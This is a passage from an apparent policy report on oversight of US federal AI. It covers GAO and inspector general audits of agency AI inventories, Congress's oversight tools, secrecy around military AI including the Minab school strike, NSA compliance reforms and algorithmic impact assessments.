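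The IRS used to check the quality of each entry, but it suspended these checks in early 2025 after losing staff. Its research unit alone reported losing 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. Officials told GAO that they would rather receive an incomplete entry than none. That was a sensible choice for a small team, since an auditor can start with just a name and a contact, but those aren't enough to judge whether a system needs OMB's safeguards.

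The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and acted on one problem before GAO published the report. In February 2026, while the agency had a draft of the report for comment, it issued a new policy that explained how the rules apply to contractors' AI and to law enforcement. It also brought back expert reviews of high-impact AI. The agency had suspended its central reviews of AI about 11 months earlier because federal guidance was changing.

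In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, looked at how the agency checks the data behind its AI. TIGTA found documents describing these checks for only one of five uses, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). IRS managers said they had done the checks but had not made it a priority to document or standardize them, and they agreed to do both. For the high-impact AI it was already using, the agency said it would complete impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for the minimum practices.

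#### The Small Business Administration

The SBA published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, SBA officials said they had believed until 2023 that there was nothing to report. But the agency had used machine learning since 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. The people compiling the inventory missed this because they asked only within the chief information officer's office.

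By 2024 the SBA had an internal list of 21 AI uses and had promised on its website to publish an inventory that December. It did not publish one, and officials could not explain why. The responsible staff had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions or procedures. GAO's only recommendation was that the SBA write policies for its inventory and define who is responsible, and the agency agreed.

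In September, four months after GAO's report, the SBA's inspector general found another missing system, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general also reported that the agency had no finished AI strategy or policy on generative AI, according to FedScoop. The SBA had now left out fraud detection tools under two administrations. Its explanation for the first omission was that nobody had asked the right office.

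#### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security had done more than the SBA by the time its inspector general reported in January 2025. It had issued AI guidance, appointed a Chief AI Officer and set up several working groups. The inspector general still made 20 recommendations, including some on tracking the department's AI and checking its compliance with privacy and civil rights requirements.

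#### Why self-reporting fails

At Agriculture, the IRS and the SBA, the people compiling the inventory relied on program staff to report AI systems. Staff may not know that a contractor's product contains AI, may not realize the rules apply to them, or may prefer not to attract attention. Reporting a system also creates work, because systems labeled high-impact must be tested and assessed. An official who leaves a system off the inventory avoids that work, and the omission may go unnoticed for years.

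Agencies could check these reports against evidence that no one has to volunteer. GAO suggested that the IRS search its contracts for AI. Procurement officials pointed out that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without naming the technology, but one official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible. The IRS already owned software that should be able to search the full text of its contracts. In an earlier audit, TIGTA recommended using internet traffic records to find staff who visit outside AI sites. The aim was to stop leaks of sensitive information, but the same records could reveal AI that is missing from the inventory.

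The late policies are easier to excuse, because OMB replaced its 2024 rules in April 2025 and agencies had to rewrite policies they had only just issued. IRS procurement officials were waiting for instructions from the Treasury Department, which was responding to OMB. The SBA paused all its AI in March 2025 while it reviewed its uses and policies. The rule change made some delay inevitable, but it does not explain the SBA's four years without an inventory.

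### Do audits reward paperwork?

A program manager could fairly complain that these auditors mostly counted documents. The IRS says it tested its data, but the auditors still criticized it for not documenting the tests. The Department of Agriculture can close its inspector general's recommendations by producing an assessment template, a checklist, evidence of a policy review and a description of a process. None of these would prove that any AI system had become safer or more accurate. A mediocre model with extensive documentation could do better in such an audit than a good model with little, and the time staff spend on documentation leaves them less time for testing.

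If nobody recorded a test, auditors cannot tell whether it was run except by taking the manager's word for it. The agency has the same problem once the manager leaves, as the SBA found when it could not explain its own decisions from 2024.

GAO has also told auditors to look beyond documents. It published an AI accountability framework in June 2021, with practices for agencies and questions and procedures for auditors, under four headings:

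- **Governance:** whether the agency has clear goals, assigns responsibility and manages risk.
- **Data:** whether the data used to build and run the system are reliable and represent the people or situations it will encounter.
- **Performance:** whether the system and its separate components produce results that meet the program's goals.
- **Monitoring:** whether the system keeps working as conditions change, and whether the agency should expand or retire it.

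Only the first of these is mainly about management. GAO applied the framework to a Homeland Security tool that finds personal information in reports of cyber threats. In February 2024, it reported that the department had fully followed four of 11 practices. The department had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. These failures matter because a tool that learns from poor examples may miss the personal information it is supposed to find.

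The framework also shows why it matters how an agency lists its AI uses in an inventory. The IRS built a model to help choose tax returns to audit for research, and two other units later adopted it to choose returns they suspected of breaking the rules. The agency listed all three uses as one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO thought they should be separate, since they affect different groups of taxpayers and might carry different risks. GAO had the better argument, because if the agency treats the new uses as part of the old one, staff have no obvious occasion to check whether the model works for the new groups of taxpayers, or whether any of the uses is high-impact.

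Auditors sometimes examine the service directly. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, published in June 2026, examined whether the IRS's chat services help people meet their tax obligations. It identified 29 chatbot responses, and 44 keywords or questions, for which the bot gave too little information or did not recognize what the taxpayer wanted. Bad answers could lead people to file incorrect returns, according to The Trusted Professional, an accounting publication. This finding would matter far more to taxpayers than whether the IRS had completed every field of its inventory.

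But poor records hindered this audit too. FedScoop reported that one IRS report showed a single employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the agency's limit was three. The IRS admitted that the figure was wrong. It had set no performance measures for its chat services because it still considered them a pilot, even though live chat began in 2017 and the chatbots in 2021, and millions of people had used them. To judge whether a service works, auditors need accurate data collected while it is running.

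The complaint about paperwork is therefore partly right. Of the 2026 audits described here, only the one on IRS chat services reported on the quality of a system's answers. The others found that agencies lacked the means to know whether their AI worked, which is a serious finding but leaves open the more important question of whether it did. Inspectors general could often test the systems themselves. VA's inspectors, whose team included a physician, could have run 100 visit transcripts through VA GPT and counted the mistakes. Auditors of the claims model could run the surname experiment. These tests would take time and skill, but they would make it much harder for an agency to say that the only problem was a missing form.

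### What auditors cannot do

Agencies can reject audit recommendations but seldom do so openly. GAO and the inspectors general at Agriculture, VA and the SBA made 22 recommendations in the 2026 reports on those three agencies and GAO's report on the IRS. The agencies accepted all 22, one only in principle. Agreeing is easy at first, since it ends the argument and lets the agency choose its own completion date.

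Agencies can take much longer to act on the advice. In June 2025, TIGTA told an IRS director that a chatbot for people who owe taxes had technical problems and answered some questions inadequately. TIGTA recommended repairing the chatbot's broken links, improving its responses and letting people type questions in Spanish. When the audit came out a year later, TIGTA (2026) listed the recommendation as open. Two recommendations from TIGTA's earlier audit of AI governance at the IRS were also still open in November 2025, including one to speed up the new system for overseeing AI.

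Audits are slow as well. GAO worked on its IRS report from April 2024 to March 2026 and on its SBA report from September 2024 to May 2026. By the time GAO reported that the IRS had two similar tools for modernizing old computer code, the agency had retired both. In May 2026, Agriculture's inspectors published their findings on an inventory from 2024. A short early warning like VA's can reduce the delay, but auditors issue it before they have finished gathering evidence.

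Auditors also cannot decide anyone's legal claim. VA OIG noted that its findings do not define a standard of medical care or establish legal liability. A veteran whose doctor relied on a false AI-written note could use the report to show that VA knew about the risk, but would still have to prove the rest of the case in court.

The SBA's fraud pilot shows how little an auditor can do when managers disagree. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact because the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. SBA managers said it did not qualify, even though fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The agency then agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact AI, which commits it to reconsider how it applies the label but not to change its decision on the pilot. The inspector general can publish the disagreement and keep the recommendation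 open until the SBA provides evidence of the new process, but the agency still decides whether borrowers get the safeguards.

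## Congress, and the systems courts rarely see

Unlike the Small Business Administration's inspector general, Congress can pass a law requiring safeguards for borrowers whose loans a model flags as fraudulent, or refuse to fund the model. It seldom does either over a single system. More often, it requires agencies to produce information and leaves others to read it.

### Laws, reports and money

Much of what OMB asks of agencies is based on two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on the use of AI and required agencies to publish plans for following it. Section 7225 of Public Law 117-263, a defense act from December 2022, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI use cases and make them public. That requirement lasts only five years. Unless Congress renews it, the inventories will depend on whether OMB keeps asking for them from early 2028.

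Neither law sets a penalty for ignoring it. OMB's guidance was due in September 2021, but GAO found in December 2023 that agencies still had no government-wide guidance on how to acquire and use AI. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024. GAO's criticism may have helped, but President Biden had also ordered the guidance in October 2023.

OMB can replace its guidance at any time, as it did in 2025. In December 2024, a House committee endorsed a bill to put similar rules into law. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), agencies would have had to tell people in plain language when AI had "substantively and meaningfully" informed a decision about them, and to offer a review independent of the AI where appropriate. Before first using a high-risk system, an agency would have had to publish a charter naming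 the official responsible for the system's output and listing any audits. Inspectors general would have evaluated every agency's AI governance every two years. For national security systems, agencies would have kept the same charter in secret, available to inspectors with a clearance.

That Congress ended about two weeks later without passing the bill. OMB's safeguards still rest on memoranda. Any similar bill now pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

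Congress also requires agencies to send it reports on particular subjects. The number it required from the Defense Department rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020, according to GAO figures in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Officials can take three to six months just to identify the requirements and assign them to the right teams. The department now uses AI to help draft these reports, but how it checks them is unclear. If nobody does, a committee may question military officials using figures that a language model invented.

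Members of Congress can question officials at public hearings, and committees can subpoena witnesses and documents. The majority party normally controls subpoenas, so a president whose party controls both chambers has less to fear from them.

Members of Congress who want facts instead of testimony can ask GAO. In a 2021 review of facial recognition, one agency told GAO that its employees did not use systems belonging to outside organizations. GAO's question led the agency to poll its employees, and it learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on such systems.

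However, GAO depends on agencies to provide information. It reviewed six agencies to find out what access DOGE, the cost-cutting unit, had gained to their systems, but could not establish the full extent of that access or whether staff had followed security rules. Agencies withheld records, and two disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). GAO can sue for records, but in 2002 a judge dismissed its suit against Vice President Dick Cheney over his energy task force.

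Control over spending is Congress's strongest tool, but it is hard to use precisely. Members can forbid spending on a system, but it may be part of a program their constituents rely on. They can also withhold something the agency's leaders want until the agency delivers a report, as senators tried to do in 2026 with the defense secretary's travel budget.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, gives the standard account of how Congress divides its oversight work. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, aiming to catch and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress.

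McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints, to "police patrols", which inspect agencies routinely. Patrols take up time on agencies that nobody is unhappy with and, because they only take samples, miss many that are doing harm. Complaints lead members to problems voters care about, and members get the credit for solving them. Congress had mostly chosen to oversee agencies this way, which scholars who saw few routine inspections had mistaken for neglect.

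Patrol and alarm oversight both need agencies to do some work beforehand. An inventory helps a patrol because an auditor can choose entries from it and ask for the files. Notices, appeals and feedback forms serve as alarms. Agencies compile the inventory and write the notices, so they decide how well both kinds of oversight work.

Relying on alarms makes sense only if people know when something has gone wrong and roughly what it was. Each month, the claims model wrongly flags 196 people who recently changed their surname. OMB no longer requires agencies to tell these people that AI was involved, so someone whose payment has stopped will complain about the payment and have no reason to mention a model or a surname.

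Even if all 196 wrote to their representatives, each of the 435 House offices would receive, on average, one such letter every two months or so. A caseworker would ask the agency about that constituent, the agency would clear the file and restore the payment, and the office would consider the matter solved. The House would receive 196 letters in a month without anyone noticing the pattern. An auditor with the agency's data could find it in an afternoon, which is a good reason for Congress to patrol AI systems more than McCubbins and Schwartz would have recommended for human officials.

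Patrols also miss things because agencies leave systems off the list, as the auditors at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration found. Congress therefore learns a good deal from people outside the official process.

One route is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. In 2019, researchers at Georgetown University used public records requests to show that immigration agents and the FBI had run facial recognition searches on state driver's license photos. Few of the drivers could have complained, because few knew about the searches. But requesters have to know roughly what to ask for, and agencies can take years to reply and can legally withhold trade secrets, internal advice and details of police techniques. Those exceptions cover much of what someone would want to know about a vendor's fraud model.

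Journalists and whistleblowers supplied most of what Congress first heard about DOGE's use of AI. *Statement for the Record* (Marwick and Chen, 2025), prepared for a House hearing that June, described DOGE staff putting protected personal data into large language models. Marwick and Chen worked at Data & Society, a research institute critical of DOGE, and had no inside access. Their evidence about the language models came from WIRED and Reuters, and other parts of their account came from a whistleblower at a labor agency. DOGE maintained that public records laws did not apply to it, so outsiders had to rely heavily on leaks to learn what it was doing.

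Leaks are a poor substitute for an inventory. They depend on someone willing to risk a job, and they reveal only what that person happened to see. A whistleblower is also more likely to come forward about a scandal than about a model with a slightly excessive error rate.

### Secret systems

Oversight is harder in defense and intelligence, where agencies may lawfully hide a system's existence and several legal doctrines usually keep courts from intervening. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and a judge may have to dismiss a case that cannot proceed without it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain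 to. The Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts review military authority exercised in the field in wartime. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American cruise missiles had destroyed, holding that judges may not second-guess the President's choice of a military target.

OMB's rules exempt national security systems, so they do not fill the gap. The legal definition covers systems that handle classified information or are used for intelligence or the command of military forces and weapons. It leaves out routine administration, so a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about pay should still follow OMB's safeguards. But that chatbot will not appear in a public inventory either, because the Defense Department is exempt from filing one. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies in 2025, it could review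 only 11 inventories for this reason.

President Biden issued a separate framework for national security AI in October 2024. It banned a few uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required agencies to list and test their high-impact systems. According to GAO, the White House wrote it to carry out part of an executive order on AI that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Trump also told officials to review everything done under that order, so the 2024 safeguards may no longer apply in their original form.

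GAO traces the Defense Department's rules for what it calls Responsible AI from a set of ethical principles in 2020, through six tenets in 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks, to a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. The strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force and added that Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A separate directive, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. It offers little protection against bad recommendations from software that suggests targets for people to approve, because that software is not a weapon.

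The Secretary can rewrite any of these documents with a memo. The laws of war and statutes on surveillance and privacy still bind the department, but they contain little about how to test a model.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, argued in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI worsens an old secrecy problem. National security agencies already work inside a black box that is closed to the public and only partly visible to Congress and the courts. When those agencies adopt machine learning, they put a second box inside the first. A committee member with a clearance may gain access to a system and find that its operators cannot fully explain its results. The government lawyers and policy officials who normally question each other's reasoning may face the same problem.

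Deeks has suggested that Congress treat the riskiest national security AI somewhat like covert action, which the President must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees. This would at least identify a person who had accepted the risk. But the executive branch would decide which systems were risky enough, and civilian agencies have sometimes been reluctant to apply the high-impact label to their own systems.

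### Three of ten posts

Much of the responsibility for checking military AI therefore falls on the department itself. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office both sets the department's AI policy and encourages the use of AI, a combination also found in civilian agencies. Four older organizations merged to form the office in 2022, according to the DoD Inspector General (2024). Within it, a Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring.

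A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO reported in October, and Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) confirmed, that the office had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The whole office had also lost rank in August 2025, when the department placed it under one of the under secretaries. Its chief had originally reported to the deputy secretary, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as an attempt to create an "empowered" office.

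The work has fallen behind, as one would expect with only three people doing it. A council meant to help the military services solve problems with Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration would have helped with difficulties they had during that time. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

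GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. For four of the ten, respondents said no requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and for three they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks. Ten cases cannot represent the 378 the department had counted by February, a number its officials thought was too low. But the department had agreed to discuss these ten with an auditor, and oversight of the others is probably not much better.

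The department agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. GAO set no completion date. In an earlier report, GAO had asked the office to assign responsibility for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed at first, then said in an August 2024 plan that it agreed fully. GAO still listed that advice as open in May 2026, and has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry it out.

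A Senate committee requested the October report in 2024, and GAO took about two years to complete it. During that time, the department reorganized the office under review, changed its strategy and went to war.

Even an office that Congress creates by law can shrink quickly. Congress set up the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge their own purchases. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the change would improve readiness. Staffing has since partly recovered.

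### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school next to a Revolutionary Guard base in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Others have put the toll above 165. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. American officials said early on that the United States was responsible and that old intelligence was probably to blame. By September, the military had still not formally accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

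It is also well established that the military used the Maven Smart System heavily that day. Maven, which Palantir supplies, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds.

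The only accounts of Maven's role in this strike come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg's sources, as summarized by EconoTimes, said that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

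IBTimes UK's September headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), goes further than this evidence allows. The unpublished review reportedly listed reliance on Maven alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had mostly worked as intended and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

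These accounts are compatible. Errors in records led to deaths before anyone used AI to choose targets. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials misidentified the building, partly because their maps and databases were out of date. Maven may have made such an error more dangerous by cutting hours of work to minutes, which left less time to check how old the record was. A person who approves a target in those conditions may provide very little oversight, despite being in the loop.

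Officials have defended AI targeting as more precise, but Shabibi (2026) says in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced civilian harm. A military that strikes more targets will probably kill more civilians with any method, so the rise in deaths does not prove that AI was the cause. Settling the question would require comparing the error rate per strike with and without Maven, and only the Pentagon has the data.

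The Pentagon had also weakened the internal office most likely to catch the mistake. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon began a program in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack, and ended it in 2025. The program existed to do tasks such as checking whether a supposed military site was full of children. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced deaths, though some of them may have been defending their own work, and nobody can be sure that a specialist would have looked at this building among a thousand.

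Congress has tried most of its tools to get the Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike released. Investigators were thought to have finished in May. In June, senators from both parties put a clause in the annual defense bill that would stop Hegseth's office from spending more than 25% of its travel money until he handed over the unredacted findings (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior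 officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on November 3, but by November 26, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published anything.

Without waiting for the findings to be published, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This may be sensible, since software can search a database for old entries faster than analysts can. But it also means staff who reportedly trusted one AI system too much must rely on another. Without the findings, Congress cannot judge whether the new checks address what went wrong.

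Based on the reported facts, government secrecy (Deeks's outer box) has mattered more at Minab than the AI's opacity (the inner box). An out-of-date label and overconfident staff are easy to explain, but lawmakers have struggled to obtain that explanation, and a more interpretable model would not have helped them get it.

### How a surveillance court got an inside office built

Outsiders have sometimes forced a secret agency to improve its internal checks. The best-documented case involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret to supervise some of that work.

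From 2006, the court let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. To protect people with no link to terrorism, the court allowed the agency to search for a number only if it reasonably suspected, based on specific facts, that the number was connected to a terrorist group.

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned how one part of the system actually worked and told the court. Each day the NSA's software automatically compared new call records with an "alert list" of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which (about 11%) had met the court's standard. The agency had been describing the list to the judges incorrectly for more than two years.

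Anyone who has tried to audit an AI system would recognize the NSA's explanation. Its lawyers and engineers had used the same words to mean different things, and its director told the court that no one person had a complete technical understanding of how the system fitted together. The software involved no machine learning, but even ordinary code can become hard to understand in a large organization if nobody is responsible for understanding the whole system.

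Judge Reggie Walton ruled in March 2009 that the privacy safeguards had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". Walton let the collection continue but required the agency to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. The agency also had to review the whole program, and it found and reported further violations in the process. In September, the court again let the agency decide for itself which numbers to search.

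That summer, the NSA appointed its first director of compliance, and in 2010 Congress made the post permanent by law. By 2013, the agency had more than 300 people working on compliance, about four times as many as in 2009. The timing strongly suggests that the court's order was the main cause. Walton had taken away something the agency wanted, and the agency could get it back only by showing that it could police itself. Congress has had no comparable leverage over the Pentagon since Minab, because a cap on travel money does not slow strikes.

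The new directorate did catch mistakes. An internal audit, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Washington Post published in 2013, counted 2,776 rule violations in a year at the agency's headquarters and nearby sites. A high count can indicate good internal oversight, since an office that looks for errors will find more of them. The compliance staff mattered nearly as much to the court as to the agency because, as Walton told the Post, the court could not investigate violations itself and had to rely on what the government reported.

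The directorate's job was to make analysts follow the court's rules, and it took those rules as given. Judges decided whether the law allowed the bulk collection at all, and for years they heard only the government's side. Snowden also leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, it could show that the government was collecting its data, and it sued. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorized the program.

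## What gives internal overseers independence and power

The National Security Agency's compliance staff could make demands on analysts because a court had restricted the agency's searches and might do so again. Most internal overseers don't have the backing of a court, so whether managers listen to them depends on the overseers' position inside the agency and on who outside it would notice if managers ignored them.

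### Four properties

An internal overseer can be strong in one way and weak in another, so it helps to keep four properties apart:

- **Independence:** who can remove the overseer.
- **Authority:** whether the overseer can stop a system.
- **Capacity:** whether the overseer has enough staff with the right skills.
- **Access:** whether the overseer sees the system in time to change it.

The statistician who warned about surnames in the hypothetical claims model had the skill to find the flaw and saw the model before launch. But the statistician could not stop the launch, and a manager could give the next review to someone less likely to object.

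To show that one property matters by itself, we would need an overseer who had the other three and still failed. The best example is an inspector general who lacked authority. Managers at the Small Business Administration could not dismiss their inspector general, whose staff knew enough to question the fraud model and saw it during its pilot. The managers still decided that the model was not high-impact.

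The surveillance court nearly fits the case of an overseer that lacks only access. Its judges had life tenure and could end the phone records program, but they did not know how the program really worked. They also lacked some capacity because they had no investigators.

The privacy office at the Department of Homeland Security is the nearest example of why capacity matters, though an imperfect one because the office has limited power to stop a system. A statute created the chief's post, and Congress has since added investigative powers and a requirement that the secretary report the chief's removal. Yet the department's inspector general found that the office had no formal process for choosing which programs to review or checking that reviews were finished, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Several reviews were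 incomplete, including some of generative AI tools. The inspector general blamed a shortage of resources.

No clear example has emerged of an overseer who had authority, staff and early access but failed only for lack of independence, because a superior could dismiss them. Such cases may be hard to see, since a reviewer who fears losing their job can approve the system and leave no record of disagreement.

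### Why insiders may need outsiders

The main argument for linking the two kinds of oversight has three premises:

1. Internal reviewers have little power of their own.
2. Managers listen to reviewers when ignoring them is costly.
3. Outsiders can make ignoring them costly.

It concludes that external review strengthens internal review.

The first premise is usually true, and even formal power may not be enough. The acting chair of the humanities endowment had legal control over its grants and still gave way. The second premise is plausible as long as it does not claim that cost is the only reason managers listen, since some listen because the reviewer is often right.

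The third premise needs the most support. An outsider can impose consequences only if they learn of the problem, care about it, and are able to act. The conclusion also assumes that managers will find it easier to fix the problems a reviewer finds than to keep the reviewer from finding them.

### What environmental reviews showed

The best-studied test of this argument began with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking actions that would significantly affect the environment. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined how the requirement worked at the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and maintains waterways.

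Agencies needed biologists and other specialists to write environmental impact statements. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) points out that such scientists probably value fish highly and bring that view into the agency's internal decisions. In Taylor's account, the specialists could not veto a dam, but they could warn the engineers that a weak statement would bring objections and perhaps a lawsuit. Environmental groups made that warning credible, and they relied on the specialists' published analysis to know what to object to.

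The National Environmental Policy Act gave nobody the job of enforcing it. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) describes how many agencies resisted at first. Outside pressure came from the White House and the courts. In 1970, an executive order strengthened the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, which then issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines. Courts began halting projects that had inadequate environmental impact statements. Agency employees credited this outside oversight with changing how their agencies worked.

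This history supports the second and third premises, because the basic duty stayed the same while the consequences of ignoring it became more serious. It cannot show how much of the change the courts caused, because during the same years agencies were hiring more specialists and the public was growing more worried about pollution.

Taylor concluded that an environmental unit's effectiveness depends on its commitment, its autonomy, outside support and the clarity of its goals. Taylor did not include the power to stop a project, so a specialist whom outsiders will support may not need a veto.

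But outsiders can support specialists only on questions that outsiders can raise. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policymaking* argues that opponents had challenged many highway projects and individual coal mines in court, but nobody had meaningfully evaluated the highway program or the government's policy on leasing land for coal. An agency that uses AI might likewise take great care in deciding whether to stop one claimant's payment, which can lead to a lawsuit, but little care in deciding whether to score claimants at all.

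Outside pressure on environmental reviews weakened in 2025, when the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations and the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental statements. If Taylor was right, the specialists will find it harder to persuade their colleagues, even where their duties have not changed.

### From dams to algorithms

In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed similar assessments for algorithms. Police departments would write impact statements about software that predicts crime and let the public comment on them. Selbst conceded that this would not necessarily stop a department determined to discriminate. But it would force departments to consider the question, and it would show the public how large the problem was.

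Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) gives assessments two goals. One is to make designers think about harm while the system is still easy to change. The other is to leave a record that outsiders can use to hold the designers accountable and write better policy.

Selbst doubts that enforcement alone can achieve the first goal, because an organization that assesses itself tends to reinterpret the law to suit its existing priorities. Companies turn questions of fairness into questions of cost and reputation. Selbst writes mainly about companies, but notes that agencies also reinterpret the law to suit their primary missions. The fraud unit at the claims agency might correctly describe the surname flaw as a waste of investigators' time, but never ask how it affects the claimants.

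The second goal is easier to reach because it needs only partial compliance. Even a grudging assessment can show which data a team chose and what it decided not to test.

The wording of the questions also matters. Canada requires its federal agencies to complete a questionnaire about automated decisions. When Selbst wrote, it had around 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, and the total score put a system in one of four risk levels. Selbst argued that such questions can only uncover problems that the people writing them already know about. The claims agency could truthfully answer that its model used personal information and reveal nothing about surnames. If the agency had to explain why it chose each kind of data and what effects it expected, someone would have to think about name changes.

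Fixed questions are still useful because they are harder to dodge and let an auditor compare 50 systems quickly. Selbst also wanted the law to set some concrete minimum results, since vague duties give organizations the most room for reinterpretation. For the claims model, the law could set a maximum rate of wrongful flags for any group. A reviewer could then cite that limit, and a manager could not meet it by rewriting the assessment.

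### Two agencies and one kind of chip

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what makes internal review work by comparing two agencies. Both were legally required to write a privacy impact assessment, and both were considering the same basic technology, a chip that can be read by radio without contact. The State Department wanted to put one in every American passport. Homeland Security, as part of a program called US-VISIT, wanted to put them in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when visitors left the country.

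The State Department's seven-paragraph assessment did not mention radio chips or identify any privacy risk. Staff had discussed "skimming", in which someone reads a chip without the owner's knowledge, as early as January 2003. The department did not request tests for it until February 2005, several months after completing the assessment. That month it also proposed a rule that rejected encryption because the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. This reasoning overlooked that a thief could read the chip without opening the passport.

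After public criticism, the department added encryption, a locking code and shielding in the cover. The program started a year late, and the department never considered whether a radio chip was the right choice.

Homeland Security published more than 40 pages describing how US-VISIT worked and listing each threat with the planned protection against it. The chip would hold only a number linked to a record in the department's database, so someone who skimmed it would not learn any names. The privacy office also met with privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the final design.

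Bamberger and Mulligan credit three conditions at Homeland Security that the State Department lacked:

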